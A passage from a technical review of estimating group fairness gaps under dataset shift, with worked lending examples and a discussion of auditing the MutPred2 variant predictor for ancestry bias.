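|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the old shares | 39.7 | 34.9 | 33.4 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Counting labels | 38.2 | 54.1 | 34.5 | 12.0 | 35.3 | 17.7 |
| Averaging probabilities | 29.9 | 33.7 | 32.5 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Adjusted counting | 10.3 | 49.5 | 34.1 | 8.3 | 38.1 | 33.7 |
| Adjusted averaging | 6.1 | 25.2 | 25.9 | 5.5 | 26.5 | 29.9 |
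| SLD | 5.5 | 16.9 | 19.0 | 2.5 | 13.5 | 5.3 |

Averaging probabilities, which relies on the same assumption as reweighting, was accurate when the population had not changed. Its average error also stayed below 3 points in both protocols that altered only the lending classifier's training data. When the group shares changed, it failed badly, and SLD did best on all three datasets. SLD came within 10 points of the true gap in 85% of runs on Adult, but only 39% on COMPAS and 33% on the credit card data, where the features seem to predict the group less well.

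These results favour the corrected methods in one respect, because Fabris and colleagues changed the group shares by sampling at random among people with the same group and decision. This kept the distribution of features among those people the same, as the corrections require. None of the protocols tested the shift that reweighting can handle, in which the distribution of features changes but the probability of group membership given those features does not. The table is therefore good evidence of how the methods perform when group shares change this way, but not of how often real populations change this way.

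Adjusted counting also needs many labelled records because the correction magnifies errors. If t − f is 0.1, an error of 1 percentage point in c becomes an error of 10 points in the group's share. When Fabris and colleagues changed the shares in the old records, they used only 1,000 of those records. On the credit card data, adjusted counting was then off by an average of 53.5 points, compared with 21.0 for using the old shares.

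Splitting the labelled records into accepted and rejected people is worthwhile because the accepted members of a group have different features from the rejected ones, so error rates measured on the whole group are wrong for each part. With a single estimator for both parts, SLD and adjusted averaging sometimes did worse than plain counting.

Estimating shares can also be better for privacy. Adjusted averaging gave much more accurate group shares than counting, without making the underlying classifier any better at identifying individuals. This matters because tools built to measure disparities can later be used on individuals. Fabris and colleagues mention a method for estimating race from surname and address that was designed to study disparities in health care. Others later used it to identify people who might be eligible for a legal settlement.

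### Group shares in search results

*Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in search results. When a recruiter searches for candidates, a group classifier may make different errors on the people who match the query than on the platform's users in general. Jaenich and colleagues therefore run the same query on a separate pool of labelled records and learn the correction from the results. This serves the same purpose as splitting loan records by decision.

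They tested the idea on 6.5 million Wikipedia articles and 97 queries. They grouped the articles by geographic location, gender and age of topic. Their fairness score measures how far the mix of groups near the top of a ranking differs from the mix among all relevant articles. The table gives the average error in that score when the labelled pool contained 10,000 articles. KDEy, a more recent method, finds the mix of groups that best reproduces the whole distribution of predicted probabilities.

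| Method | Location | Gender | Age of topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the labelled results' shares | 0.188 | 0.305 | 0.213 |
| Counting labels | 0.212 | 0.068 | 0.173 |
| Adjusted averaging | 0.298 | 0.064 | 0.285 |
| KDEy | 0.132 | 0.037 | 0.129 |

KDEy had the lowest error for every attribute, but adjusted averaging did worse than plain counting for two of the three. Adjusted averaging also performed poorly in a simpler test with two groups, and Jaenich and colleagues suggest that there were too few labelled articles in that test to learn the error rates. They kept at most 200 per group for each query. But adjusted averaging consistently beat counting when they measured the relative error in the group shares themselves, so the ranking of methods depends partly on the choice of error measure.

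The evidence is indirect for a hiring platform or a lender. Jaenich and colleagues drew both the labelled and unlabelled records from one collection of articles, and created the shift by limiting the number of labelled articles per group. They acknowledge that people who volunteer their group membership may differ from those who don't, but they did not model this difference.

### Choosing an assumption

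As with missing outcomes, a lender cannot determine from the new records which assumption holds. In the postcode example, the same 2,000 records give a gap of 0.30 if the distribution of features given group and decision stayed the same, and 0.11 if the distribution of group membership given features did. According to *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022), also by Tasche, no adjustment of one classifier's output as simple as the one for the first case works in the second, where the probability of the class given the features stays fixed.

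The choice of method should depend on how the population changed. Reweighting and averaging suit a lender that has changed its income requirements, while SLD and the adjusted methods suit one that now attracts more applicants from one group who resemble that group's earlier applicants. A move to a new city could violate the assumptions behind both sets of methods, because incomes, postcodes and their relation to group membership might all differ. In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) tested six quantification methods under several kinds of shift and found none that was robust to all of them.

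A survey of the new applicants can avoid the problem. If 400 randomly chosen applicants state their group, 200 in each, the standard error of the gap in the lending example is about 4.5 percentage points, and the estimate requires no assumption about the shift. The main risk is that some people will not answer. Fabris and colleagues cite a study in which 28% of patients were uncomfortable telling a clerk their race, with Black patients less comfortable on average than white patients. Nonresponse biases a group's estimated acceptance rate if responding is linked to the decision, but a lower response rate in one group does not by itself cause bias. If rejected members of group b answered half as often as accepted ones, the group's estimated acceptance rate would be 0.33 instead of 0.2, and the gap would shrink from 0.3 to 0.17.

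## When outcome rates change differently across groups

Adjusted counting and SLD can estimate how many applicants belong to a group, and also how many of the group's members will repay a loan. The second estimate assumes group-specific prevalence shift, which can change independence but not separation. In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan prove both results and work out how much independence changes.

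### Why separation does not change

Under this assumption, a record's density ratio depends only on its group and outcome:

w(a, y) = p_T(a, y) / p_S(a, y)

The true positive rate of group a uses only old records from group a with Y = 1, and these all have the same weight, w(a, 1). The weight therefore cancels:

TPR(a) = Σ w(a, 1)·Ŷ / Σ w(a, 1) = Σ Ŷ / (number of records)

The weight w(a, 1) cancels out of the reweighted true positive rate for group a, leaving the old, unweighted rate. In the same way, w(a, 0) cancels out of the false positive rate, so neither separation gap changes, however much prevalence changes in either group.

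In the lending example, suppose the share of group b that repays falls from 50% to 20%, while group a's share stays the same. In group b, each repayer's record gets a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and each defaulter's gets 0.8/0.5 = 1.6.

| Group b record | Old count | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score, repays | 400 | 0.4 | 160 |
| Low score, repays | 100 | 0.4 | 40 |
| High score, defaults | 100 | 1.6 | 160 |
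| Low score, defaults | 400 | 1.6 | 640 |

The true positive rate is 160/200 = 0.8 and the false positive rate is 160/800 = 0.2, as before. The lender doesn't need to estimate any weights, so these rates are as precise as the old records allow. The same argument applies to any other rule based on features and group, so a lender considering a new cutoff can calculate that cutoff's error rates from the old records.

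The result also applies to classifiers that were already unfair. If the gap in true positive rates between the groups was 0.1 before the shift, it is still 0.1 afterwards. Other properties of the classifier can get worse even while separation holds. The lender now accepts 320 of every 1,000 applicants in group b, and only half of those accepted will repay, down from 80% before the shift.

### How independence drifts

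A group's acceptance rate adds its accepted repayers to its accepted defaulters, which gives the formula linking it to prevalence. Rearranged, the formula is

AR(a) = FPR(a) + π(a) · [TPR(a) − FPR(a)]

Because the two error rates stay fixed, the acceptance rate is linear in prevalence, with slope TPR(a) − FPR(a). The slope in group b is 0.6, so when prevalence falls by 30 percentage points, the acceptance rate falls by 18 points, from 0.50 to 0.32. The independence gap grows from 0 to 0.18.

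Let Δπ(a) be the change in group a's prevalence. If independence held before the shift, it survives only if both groups' acceptance rates change by the same amount. For a classifier that does better than chance in both groups, Asiaee and Aryan write this condition as

Δπ(a) / Δπ(b) = [TPR(b) − FPR(b)] / [TPR(a) − FPR(a)]

With slopes of 0.6 in group a and 0.5 in group b, a 10-point fall in group a's prevalence would have to coincide with a 12-point fall in group b's for the two effects to be equal. There is no economic or epidemiological reason to expect such a match.

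Asiaee and Aryan also remark that independence survives if prevalence changes by the same proportion in both groups. This does not follow from their condition and is false in general. Suppose the groups have these rates:

| Group | True positive rate | False positive rate | Old prevalence | Old acceptance rate | Acceptance rate after prevalence halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
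| b | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Although prevalence halves in both groups, a gap of 0.10 opens between their acceptance rates. Changing prevalence by the same proportion in both groups preserves independence only if they have the same false positive rate, because the false positive rate is the part of the acceptance rate that does not scale with prevalence.

### Experiments on simulated and income data

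Asiaee and Aryan checked their results on simulated data with two groups and two features. In the old population, prevalence was 30% in the first group and 50% in the second. In the new populations, it ranged from 10% and 70% to 70% and 10%. The separation gap, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' true positive rates and between their false positive rates, stayed at about 0.03 throughout. The independence gap ranged from near zero to over 0.2 and closely followed the values predicted from the old error rates.

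They also resampled the Adult income records within each combination of sex and outcome, to change prevalence without changing the features of people with a given sex and outcome. They report the independence gap for these data, but not the separation gap.

| New prevalence in the two groups | Independence gap |
|---|---|
| 20% and 25% | 0.149 |
| 15% and 40% | 0.189 |
| 8% and 45% | 0.216 |

The independence gap grew as the prevalences moved apart, but it was already large when they differed by only 5 points. If men and women had the same true and false positive rates, a 5-point difference in prevalence could produce a gap of at most 0.05, so at least one of these rates must have differed between the sexes by about 0.10 or more. The classifier probably violated separation too, and would continue to violate it under this kind of shift.

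Reducing the independence gap can widen the separation gap. On simulated data, Asiaee and Aryan chose a separate cutoff for each group to equalise acceptance rates in the new population. The independence gap fell from 0.106 to 0.020, but the separation gap rose from 0.029 to about 0.15.

In all of these experiments, the researchers built the new populations to satisfy the assumption, so the results confirm the algebra but are not evidence that real populations change this way. Asiaee and Aryan also list two datasets that do cover different years, one on reoffending and one on medical spending, but report no results for them.

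### Estimating prevalence without outcomes

A lender that records group membership can count acceptances directly, and under this assumption it already knows its error rates. It needs the new prevalence for other purposes, such as predicting how many accepted applicants will default. The classifier's overall error rate in group a also depends on it:

error(a) = π(a) · [1 − TPR(a)] + [1 − π(a)] · FPR(a)

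Some fairness measures also depend on each group's prevalence. *Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts* (Biswas and Mukherjee, 2020) uses one called proportional equality, which compares the ratio of two groups' acceptance rates with the ratio of their prevalences. In the lending example, group a's acceptance rate is now 1.56 times group b's, while its prevalence is 2.5 times as high. By this measure, the lender accepts too many applicants from group b relative to group a, whereas by independence it accepts too few.

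The simplest way to estimate prevalence is to solve the acceptance equation for it:

π(a) = [AR(a) − FPR(a)] / [TPR(a) − FPR(a)]

This is adjusted counting again, with the lending classifier in place of the group classifier. For group b it gives (0.32 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.2, the correct value. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018), by Lipton, Wang and Smola, extends the method to any number of outcomes by inverting the confusion matrix, the table of how often the classifier gives each prediction for each true outcome. They prove that the estimate approaches the truth as the data grow, even if the classifier is biased or inaccurate. According to *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020), the matrix must be invertible to identify prevalence this way. With two outcomes, that only requires the true and false positive rates to differ.

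Expectation-maximisation (EM), the algorithm behind SLD, uses predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, describe its two alternating steps. Applied within one group, it works like this:

1. Start with the old prevalence, π_S, as the current estimate π.
2. Take each new person's predicted odds of a positive outcome and multiply them by [π / (1 − π)] / [π_S / (1 − π_S)].
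3. Convert the odds back to probabilities and average them to get a new π.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until π stops changing.

In group b, the old repayment probabilities are 0.8 for a high score and 0.2 for a low one. With 32% high scores, the first average is 0.32 · 0.8 + 0.68 · 0.2 = 0.392. This is also the estimate under covariate shift, because it uses the old repayment rate at each score. Later rounds lower those rates until their average matches the prevalence estimate used to compute them. The next two averages are 0.325 and 0.284, and the sequence converges to 0.2.

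*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) proves that the likelihood has no local maxima below the global maximum, so EM converges to the prevalence that makes the new records most likely, provided that the predicted probabilities are correct.

### Weak classifiers and wrong probabilities

Inversion is unstable when the classifier is weak, as is adjusted counting for group shares. Suppose the lender has 500 old repayers, 500 old defaulters and 1,000 new applicants in group b. The standard error of the estimated prevalence, including sampling error from all three sets, is about 3.5 percentage points. If the classifier's rates were 0.55 and 0.45 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, the standard error would be about 24 points, and the estimate would be negative more than a fifth of the time.

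Lipton and colleagues give a bound on the squared error that quadruples when the matrix's smallest singular value halves. This value is zero if the classifier cannot tell the outcomes apart. When it is below a chosen limit, their procedure for retraining a classifier makes no correction.

González and colleagues saw this instability when they estimated the share of Amazon reviews that were positive. Among the 100 largest errors of adjusted counting under prevalence shift, 46 had a denominator below 0.05, and 36 involved estimates that they had to clip to between 0 and 1. The anomalously large errors came from training samples in which only 2% of reviews were positive, or only 2% negative, so one of the two rates was estimated from very few records.

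*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) avoids impossible estimates by choosing the prevalence that makes the observed decisions most likely. With two outcomes, this amounts to clipping the estimate, so a negative value becomes 0 and a value above 1 becomes 1. However, an impossible estimate can also mean that the prevalence-shift assumption is false. Under that assumption, at least 20% of group b should have high scores. If only 100 of 1,000 new applicants did, the share would be almost five standard errors too low, and clipping would hide the discrepancy.

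EM is sensitive to the quality of the model's probabilities. Suppose the lender's model is overconfident, predicting repayment probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for applicants who repaid at rates of 0.8 and 0.2 in the old data. EM then estimates group b's prevalence at 0.275 instead of 0.2, and a larger sample of new applicants would not correct the error. Inversion still gives 0.2, because it uses the lender's measured error rates. *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022) points out that with poor probabilities, EM no longer maximises the likelihood even approximately. The usual remedy is to recalibrate the model on held-out old records, and the lender should do this separately for each group.

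With good probabilities, EM is usually more accurate than inversion because it uses the probabilities, not just the decisions. In González and colleagues' tests, when prevalence differed by 50 points between the training and test data, the average error was about 9 points for adjusted counting (an inversion method) and 2–3 points for SLD (an EM method). Asiaee and Aryan found almost no difference between EM and inversion, but their models were calibrated and they had at least 500 new records per group.

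Zhang and colleagues propose a method that needs a weaker form of calibration. It starts with the most confident predictions and updates the estimated prevalence one record at a time. It was more accurate than EM on two standard image datasets. However, it relies on the model being confident and right about most records, which is hard to achieve when predicting loan repayment.

### A test on reoffending records

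Biswas and Mukherjee estimated prevalence on real records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. They trained on people screened in 2013 and estimated the share of reoffenders among people screened in 2014, applying adjusted averaging separately to each group.

| Group | Reoffended, 2013 | Reoffended, 2014 | Estimate for 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 32.7% | 63.6% | 59.2% |
| Black defendants | 48.6% | 70.6% | 64.4% |

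The estimates captured most of the increase in both groups without using any 2014 outcomes, but the increase is probably largely an error in the data. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) examined the file of two-year outcomes that the news organisation ProPublica compiled and many researchers use. ProPublica had less than two years of follow-up for people screened after 1 April 2014, so it dropped those who had not reoffended but kept the 998 who had. Removing these 998 people lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

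This mistake produces something close to a pure prevalence shift. Dropping people according to their outcome changes the share of reoffenders but has little effect on the features of the reoffenders and non-reoffenders who remain. As the theory predicts, Barenstein found that correcting the file leaves the false positive rate unchanged and barely affects the false negative rate. The shift is not purely one of prevalence, because anyone kept after April 2014 must have reoffended fairly soon. Even so, these records were an unusually favourable test for a method that assumes prevalence shift.

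Biswas and Mukherjee also tested the method on a US survey of medical spending, where prevalence hardly changed between 2015 and 2016. In one group it stayed at 25.3%, and the estimate was 27.3%. In the other it fell from 12.4% to 11.7%, and the estimate was 12.3%. The 2-point error in the first group is small, but it is larger than the real change in either group.

### Two answers from the same records

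A lender sees that the share of high scores in group b has fallen from 50% to 32%, but does not know that the group's repayment rate has fallen to 20%. Covariate shift explains the same records equally well, with weights of 0.32/0.5 = 0.64 for a high score and 0.68/0.5 = 1.36 for a low one.

| Group b after the shift | Under prevalence shift | Under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment among high scores | 50% | 80% |
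| Repayment among low scores | 5.9% | 20% |
| Prevalence | 20% | 39.2% |
| True positive rate | 0.8 | 0.653 |
| True positive gap with group a | 0 | 0.147 |
| False positive rate | 0.2 | 0.105 |
| False positive gap with group a | 0 | 0.095 |
| Independence gap with group a | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The independence gap is the same in both columns, but the separation gaps depend entirely on the assumption. In this example, the classifier's accuracy is also 80% in both columns. The true separation gap need not lie between the two estimates, because repayment at each score could have changed in other ways. Bounding it requires further assumptions.

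Choosing the wrong assumption can cause large errors. González and colleagues trained on reviews of electronics and tested on reviews of books, keeping the share of positive reviews at 50%, a change they treat as covariate shift. SLD was off by 20 points on average, while averaging the unadjusted probabilities was off by 6.5.

Lipton and colleagues suggest that prevalence shift is plausible when the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, and that covariate shift is more plausible when the features cause the outcome. Credit data fit neither pattern well. If a factory closes, its workers may miss card payments, which lowers their credit scores, and they may also become less likely to repay a new loan. Lipton and colleagues note that when a hidden variable like this affects both features and outcomes, neither assumption is exactly true. Prevalence shift also fails if the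 mix of people within an outcome changes, for example if group b's repayers are now younger.

New records can sometimes rule out prevalence shift if they contain more information than a single yes-or-no feature. Suppose the score has three levels, and 30% of old repayers and 30% of old defaulters in group b had medium scores. Any mixture of the two would also have 30% medium scores, so if 45% of a large sample of new applicants in group b have medium scores, the prevalence-shift assumption is wrong. Lipton and colleagues describe a general version of this check, which weights the old records by the estimated change in prevalence and compares their features with those of the new records. If the assumption holds, the two should differ only by sampling error.

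Failing a check of this kind is strong evidence against prevalence shift, but passing is only weak evidence for it, because covariate shift would pass too. Covariate shift weights reproduce any new mix of features as long as the old records overlap with it.

A modest number of outcomes would distinguish the two explanations in the table. Of 100 accepted borrowers from group b, about 50 should repay under prevalence shift and about 80 under covariate shift. The lender will learn how many repaid only as the loans mature, but it will not need outcomes for anyone it rejected.

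## Genetic variant prediction across ancestry groups

Covariate shift and prevalence shift each assume that one part of the data stays fixed, but sometimes neither part does, as in databases of genetic variants. A variant is a place where a person's DNA differs from a reference sequence, and a missense variant changes a single amino acid in a protein. Some missense variants cause rare diseases and others are harmless, and laboratories use software to help predict which. If the predictions are worse for variants found in one ancestry group, patients from that group are more likely to get a wrong diagnosis or none.

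*Are Your Fairness Metrics Accurate?* (De Paolis Kaluza, Tholeti and colleagues, 2025) estimated the separation gaps of one such program, MutPred2. Each record is a variant, not a person. Y = 1 means the variant is pathogenic (causes disease), and Ŷ = 1 means MutPred2 predicts that it is. The group is the population in which the variant occurs.

The labelled records come from ClinVar, a public archive of reports on which variants cause disease. ClinVar often omits the patient's ancestry for privacy reasons. The unlabelled records come from gnomAD, a database of variants in the general population that gives each variant's frequency by ancestry group, but not whether the variant is harmful.

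ClinVar's records come from patients and over-represent well-studied genes and populations that laboratories sequence often, so they are not a random sample of variants. *From conservation scores to language models* (Bulloni, Vescio and colleagues, 2026) reports that they also over-represent severe diseases that begin early in life. The prevalence-shift assumption is therefore doubtful, because ClinVar's pathogenic variants probably have different features from pathogenic variants in general. The covariate-shift assumption is doubtful too, because a variant found in a sick patient is more likely to be pathogenic than one with the same features found in the general population.

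### Subclasses whose shares change

De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues assume that the records with each outcome form several subclasses. The distribution of features within a subclass is the same in both populations and in every group, and only the subclass's share changes. Subclasses can overlap, so the same features can occur in more than one. For group a and outcome y, the distribution of features is

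p(x | y, a) = Σ share_k · f_k(x)

where the sum runs over the subclasses k of outcome y. The shapes f_k are fixed, while the shares depend on the group and the population.

The lending example shows how this allows both p(x | y) and p(y | x) to change. Suppose group b's repayers are either established residents, 90% of whom have high scores, or newcomers, 40% of whom do. Newcomers become a larger share of the repayers, but 50% of applicants still repay, and 20% of defaulters still have high scores.

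| Group b | Old | New |
|---|---|---|
| Established residents among repayers | 80% | 30% |
| High scores among repayers | 80% | 55% |
| Repayment among high scores | 80% | 73% |
| Repayment among low scores | 20% | 36% |

The classifier accepts only high scores, so its true positive rate falls from 0.8 to 0.55. Assuming prevalence shift would give an estimate of 0.8, and assuming covariate shift would give 0.71. Both estimates are too high, so the range between them doesn't contain the true rate.

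This flexibility requires new records with enough information to estimate all the shares. A lender with only a high-or-low score could not estimate them, because many combinations of shares and repayment rates would produce the 37.5% of high scores it sees among group b's new applicants. The method needs features rich enough to distinguish the subclasses, especially those of repayers from those of defaulters.

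### Fitting the subclasses

De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues give every subclass a multivariate normal distribution, which looks like a bell-shaped cloud of records. They then use expectation-maximisation to estimate the position, spread and share of each cloud:

1. Fit one set of clouds to the labelled positives and another to the labelled negatives. Assign each unlabelled record to the nearest cloud to get starting values for the new shares.
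2. For each labelled record, calculate the probability that it belongs to each subclass of its known outcome. For each unlabelled record, calculate the probability for every subclass of both outcomes.
3. Average these probabilities to update the shares, and use them as weights to update each cloud's centre and spread from the labelled and unlabelled records together.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

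The probability that an unlabelled record has a positive outcome is the sum of its probabilities for the positive subclasses. Averaging this probability over a group gives the group's estimated prevalence. SLD works similarly but adjusts only the overall share of each outcome, whereas this method also adjusts the shares of the subclasses within each outcome.

One version of the algorithm estimates separate old shares for each group. The other estimates one set for all the labelled records, so it doesn't need group labels in the old data. Both versions use the same clouds for every group, so a small group can benefit from a large group's records. In 83% to 99.5% of simulation runs, fitting the groups together described the new populations better than fitting each group separately.

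Only the labelled records indicate which clouds are positive. If a positive cloud and a negative cloud nearly coincide, the algorithm can move unlabelled records from one to the other with little effect on the model's fit. The estimated prevalence and error rates can then be far off even though the fit looks good. De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues also report that the results are sensitive to the starting values.

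### Two weights for the same rate

The true positive rate of group a in deployment is the average decision among its positives:

TPR(a) = Σ p_T(x | y=1, a) · Ŷ(x)

Multiplying and dividing by the density of old positives in the same group gives

TPR(a) = Σ p_S(x | y=1, a) · ψ(x) · Ŷ(x), with ψ(x) = p_T(x | y=1, a) / p_S(x | y=1, a)

The estimate is therefore the average of ψ·Ŷ over the old positives in group a. Under prevalence shift, ψ equals 1 for every record, so the estimate equals the old rate. Here ψ varies because the mix of subclasses has changed.

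The analyst can instead multiply and divide by the density of all old positives, whatever their group:

TPR(a) = Σ p_S(x | y=1) · χ(x) · Ŷ(x), with χ(x) = p_T(x | y=1, a) / p_S(x | y=1)

This estimate averages χ·Ŷ over every old positive. It needs no group labels in the old records, but the decision must depend only on x. If the classifier uses the group, the analyst can apply group a's version of the rule to everyone. Replacing y = 1 with y = 0 gives the two versions of the false positive rate.

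The numerator of χ still describes one group, so each old record gets a separate weight for estimating each group's rate, unlike the pooled weights that hid the gap in the lending example. Suppose the lender's old data contains 1,000 repayers with no group labels, of whom 800 have high scores. For group b, a high score gets a weight of 0.55/0.8 = 0.69 and a low score gets 0.45/0.2 = 2.25, so the estimated true positive rate is 0.55. For group a, whose repayers have not changed, all the weights are 1 and the estimated rate is 0.8.

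The second estimate usually varies less because it uses more records. In the example, group b's own 500 repayers would have an effective sample size of 360, compared with 719 for all 1,000. With correct weights and large samples, using every group's records never reduces the effective sample size, because group a's records are part of the pool and the pooled density at any x is therefore at least the group's own density times its share of the pool. The gain is largest when the groups' positives have similar features, and it disappears when their features don't overlap.

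The subclass model also limits how large ψ can get. Both of its densities are mixtures of the same subclass distributions, so their ratio cannot exceed the largest ratio of any subclass's new share to its old share. If newcomers go from 20% to 70% of group b's repayers, no repayer can have a weight above 3.5. Weights become very large only if some subclass was very rare among the old records.

Both estimates divide by the number of old records. This is correct in large samples, because ψ and χ each average 1, but in small samples it is safer to divide by the sum of the weights, as in the lending example.

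### Tests on simulated data

De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues simulated data with two or eight features and two, four or eight subclasses per outcome. For each of the six settings, they generated 315 datasets of 25,000 records, with either half or a tenth of them labelled. The two groups were the same size in some tests, while in others one group supplied 10% of the unlabelled records and 5% of the labelled ones. They measured the strength of the shift by how well an ideal classifier could tell old records from new ones with the same group and outcome.

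They estimated gaps in true positive rates, false positive rates and precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. Under the strongest shifts, the uncorrected estimates were off by as much as 0.25 to 0.4 on average, an error large enough that a very unfair classifier could look fair. The error in the reweighted estimates rose only slightly as the shift grew.

The hardest setting combined few labels with a small minority, which left about 125 labelled minority records across both outcomes. In that setting, weighting only the group's own records did slightly worse for the two separation gaps than a Bayesian method by Ji and colleagues that does not correct for a shift. Weighting all groups' records beat that method in every setting. The version that ignored group labels in the old data did about as well as the version that used them.

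De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues also computed the weights from the true subclasses and shares. The errors were then only slightly lower, and they did not grow with the shift. Most of the error in the ordinary estimates was therefore sampling noise, which even perfect weights would not remove.

These conditions are favourable because the simulated data followed the assumed model exactly and the researchers set the number of subclasses to its true value. With real data, an analyst has to choose the number, for example by checking how well each choice describes held-out records. A mixture of enough normal distributions can approximate almost any continuous distribution, but this does not guarantee that the new positives are a mixture of the same normal distributions as the old ones. The simulations do not show how large the errors become when that assumption fails.

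### The MutPred2 audit

For the audit, De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues took missense variants from ClinVar that were clearly classified as benign or pathogenic. They also took 3,061,576 variants from gnomAD, of which 1,458,756 had frequency data, and kept the 851,704 of those that occur in only one population. They compared European variants (excluding Finnish ones) with African and African American, East Asian, Middle Eastern and South Asian variants. ClinVar lacks ancestry data, so they could not use the first weight and used the second instead. They reduced MutPred2's features to 16 combinations and fitted eight subclasses per outcome.

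MutPred2 gives each variant a score between 0 and 1. Clinical guidelines treat scores of at least 0.737, 0.829 and 0.932 as supporting, moderate and strong evidence of pathogenicity, which laboratories combine with other evidence. The audit treated each threshold as a yes-or-no decision. Four comparison groups, three thresholds and three measures gave 36 gaps. The table shows the largest gap for each measure.

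| Measure | Threshold | European | Comparison group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.829 | 0.566 | 0.555 (African) | 0.011 |
| False positive rate | 0.737 | 0.068 | 0.063 (African) | 0.005 |
| Precision | 0.737 | 0.840 | 0.820 (Middle Eastern) | 0.020 |

Fifteen of the 36 gaps were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but all were small, and De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues conclude that there is minimal evidence of unfairness. At the moderate threshold, the program would miss about 11 more of every 1,000 pathogenic variants in the African group than in the European group.

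All three rates were higher for European variants in every comparison. The program therefore identified a slightly larger share of the pathogenic variants in the European group, but also wrongly flagged a slightly larger share of the benign ones. De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues suggest that a slightly lower threshold for the other groups could bring both error rates closer to the European ones.

The audit covers only variants unique to one population. MutPred2 gives a variant the same score regardless of who carries it, so including shared variants would probably have made the gaps even smaller.

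### Estimates that nobody can check

Checking these gaps would require a representative sample of variants whose ancestry and effects are both known, but ClinVar lacks the ancestry and gnomAD lacks the effects. The intervals around the estimates come from resampling the data, so they reflect chance variation but not the possibility that the subclass model is wrong.

The published figures do allow one check of plausibility. Precision depends on prevalence π as well as on the two error rates:

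precision = π · TPR / [π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR]

For European variants at the 0.737 threshold, precision is 0.840 and the false positive rate is 0.068. The true positive rate must be at least 0.566, its value at the stricter threshold, and at most 1. The formula implies that between 26% and 39% of the European variants are pathogenic.

That seems high for the general population. In *Ancestry-specific performance of variant effect predictors in clinical variant classification*, Hoffing, Zeiberg and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate of about 4 pathogenic variants per person and find that Europeans carry an average of 94 rare missense variants in disease-related genes alone, which suggests that less than 5% of rare missense variants are pathogenic. The two shares are not strictly comparable, because a variant unique to one population tends to be rarer than those in a typical genome, and rarer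 variants are more often harmful. Still, the difference is wide enough to suggest that the model assigned many harmless variants to its pathogenic subclasses.

If so, precision is the least reliable of the three measures. With a prevalence of 5% and the same false positive rate, precision would be between 0.30 and 0.44 instead of 0.84. The true and false positive rates do not depend directly on prevalence, but they would also be wrong if the misassigned variants changed the estimated mix of subclasses. The gaps between groups could still be about right if the error is similar in every group, although nothing in the data guarantees this.

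### Why another study found ancestry bias

*Pervasive ancestry bias in variant effect predictors* (Pathak, Bora and colleagues, 2024) is less reassuring. According to Bulloni and colleagues' summary, the study covered 14 ancestry groups and found that tools trained on clinical labels predict too many pathogenic variants in people of non-European ancestry. Tools trained without population data were less affected. In the audit, MutPred2 had a slightly lower false positive rate outside the European group, although its training on labelled variants might suggest it would have the same problem.

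Part of the difference may come from what the studies measured. According to Hoffing and colleagues, the differences Pathak and colleagues found were in score distributions. These can differ between groups even if a tool is equally accurate for both, just as acceptance rates can differ while separation holds. For example, people of African ancestry carry more rare missense variants than Europeans (an average of 161 in disease-related genes, compared with 94), and their variants tend to be at less evolutionarily conserved positions, so an accurate tool should give those variants lower scores on average.

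Variant frequency can also create a gap. Hoffing and colleagues found that prediction tools are more accurate for very rare variants. Far more Europeans have had their DNA sequenced, so the databases contain more of Europe's rarest variants. Suppose that in every group, a tool detects 90% of very rare pathogenic variants and 60% of less rare ones. If 80% of the European pathogenic variants in a database are very rare but only 40% of another group's are, the true positive rates are 0.84 and 0.72, a gap of 0.12 due entirely to frequency.

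Hoffing and colleagues tested MutPred2, REVEL and AlphaMissense for this. They took labelled variants from ClinVar and a second database, used gnomAD to find which populations carry each one, and measured how well the tools separated pathogenic from benign variants. When they combined all variants, nearly all of the 15 comparisons between Europeans and other groups showed a significant difference. When they compared only variants of similar frequency, 5 of 42 comparisons did, and the differences were small.

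Some of that drop may occur because dividing the variants by frequency leaves fewer in each comparison, which makes any real difference harder to detect. Frequency estimates are also less accurate for the groups with less data. Adjusting for frequency helps show whether ancestry itself affects accuracy, but a patient may care more about how well the tool works on the variants that people like them carry. The MutPred2 audit did not adjust for frequency, so its small gaps may partly reflect the same imbalance.

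The audit's result does not extend to tools other than MutPred2, which does not use a variant's frequency as a feature. A tool that treats rarity as a sign of harm could wrongly flag a harmless variant that is common in a population few laboratories have sequenced. The method cannot easily test other tools because it needs the features of every labelled and unlabelled variant. According to Hoffing and colleagues, this requirement limits it to two of the seven tools currently recommended for clinical use.

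Errors in the labels are another possible source of disagreement. Reweighting corrects for which variants enter ClinVar, but it assumes their classifications are correct. Bulloni and colleagues point out that earlier computer predictions influenced some of those classifications, which can make the tools look more accurate than they are. *Evaluating variant pathogenicity prediction tools to establish African inclusive guidelines* (2025) tested 54 tools on variants from African and European prostate cancer data, and the difference between the two groups depended on the labels. With ClinVar labels, average sensitivity was 0.77 for African variants and 0.74 for European ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. With labels from InterVar, a program that applies the clinical guidelines, the figures were 0.66 and 0.71, a significant difference.

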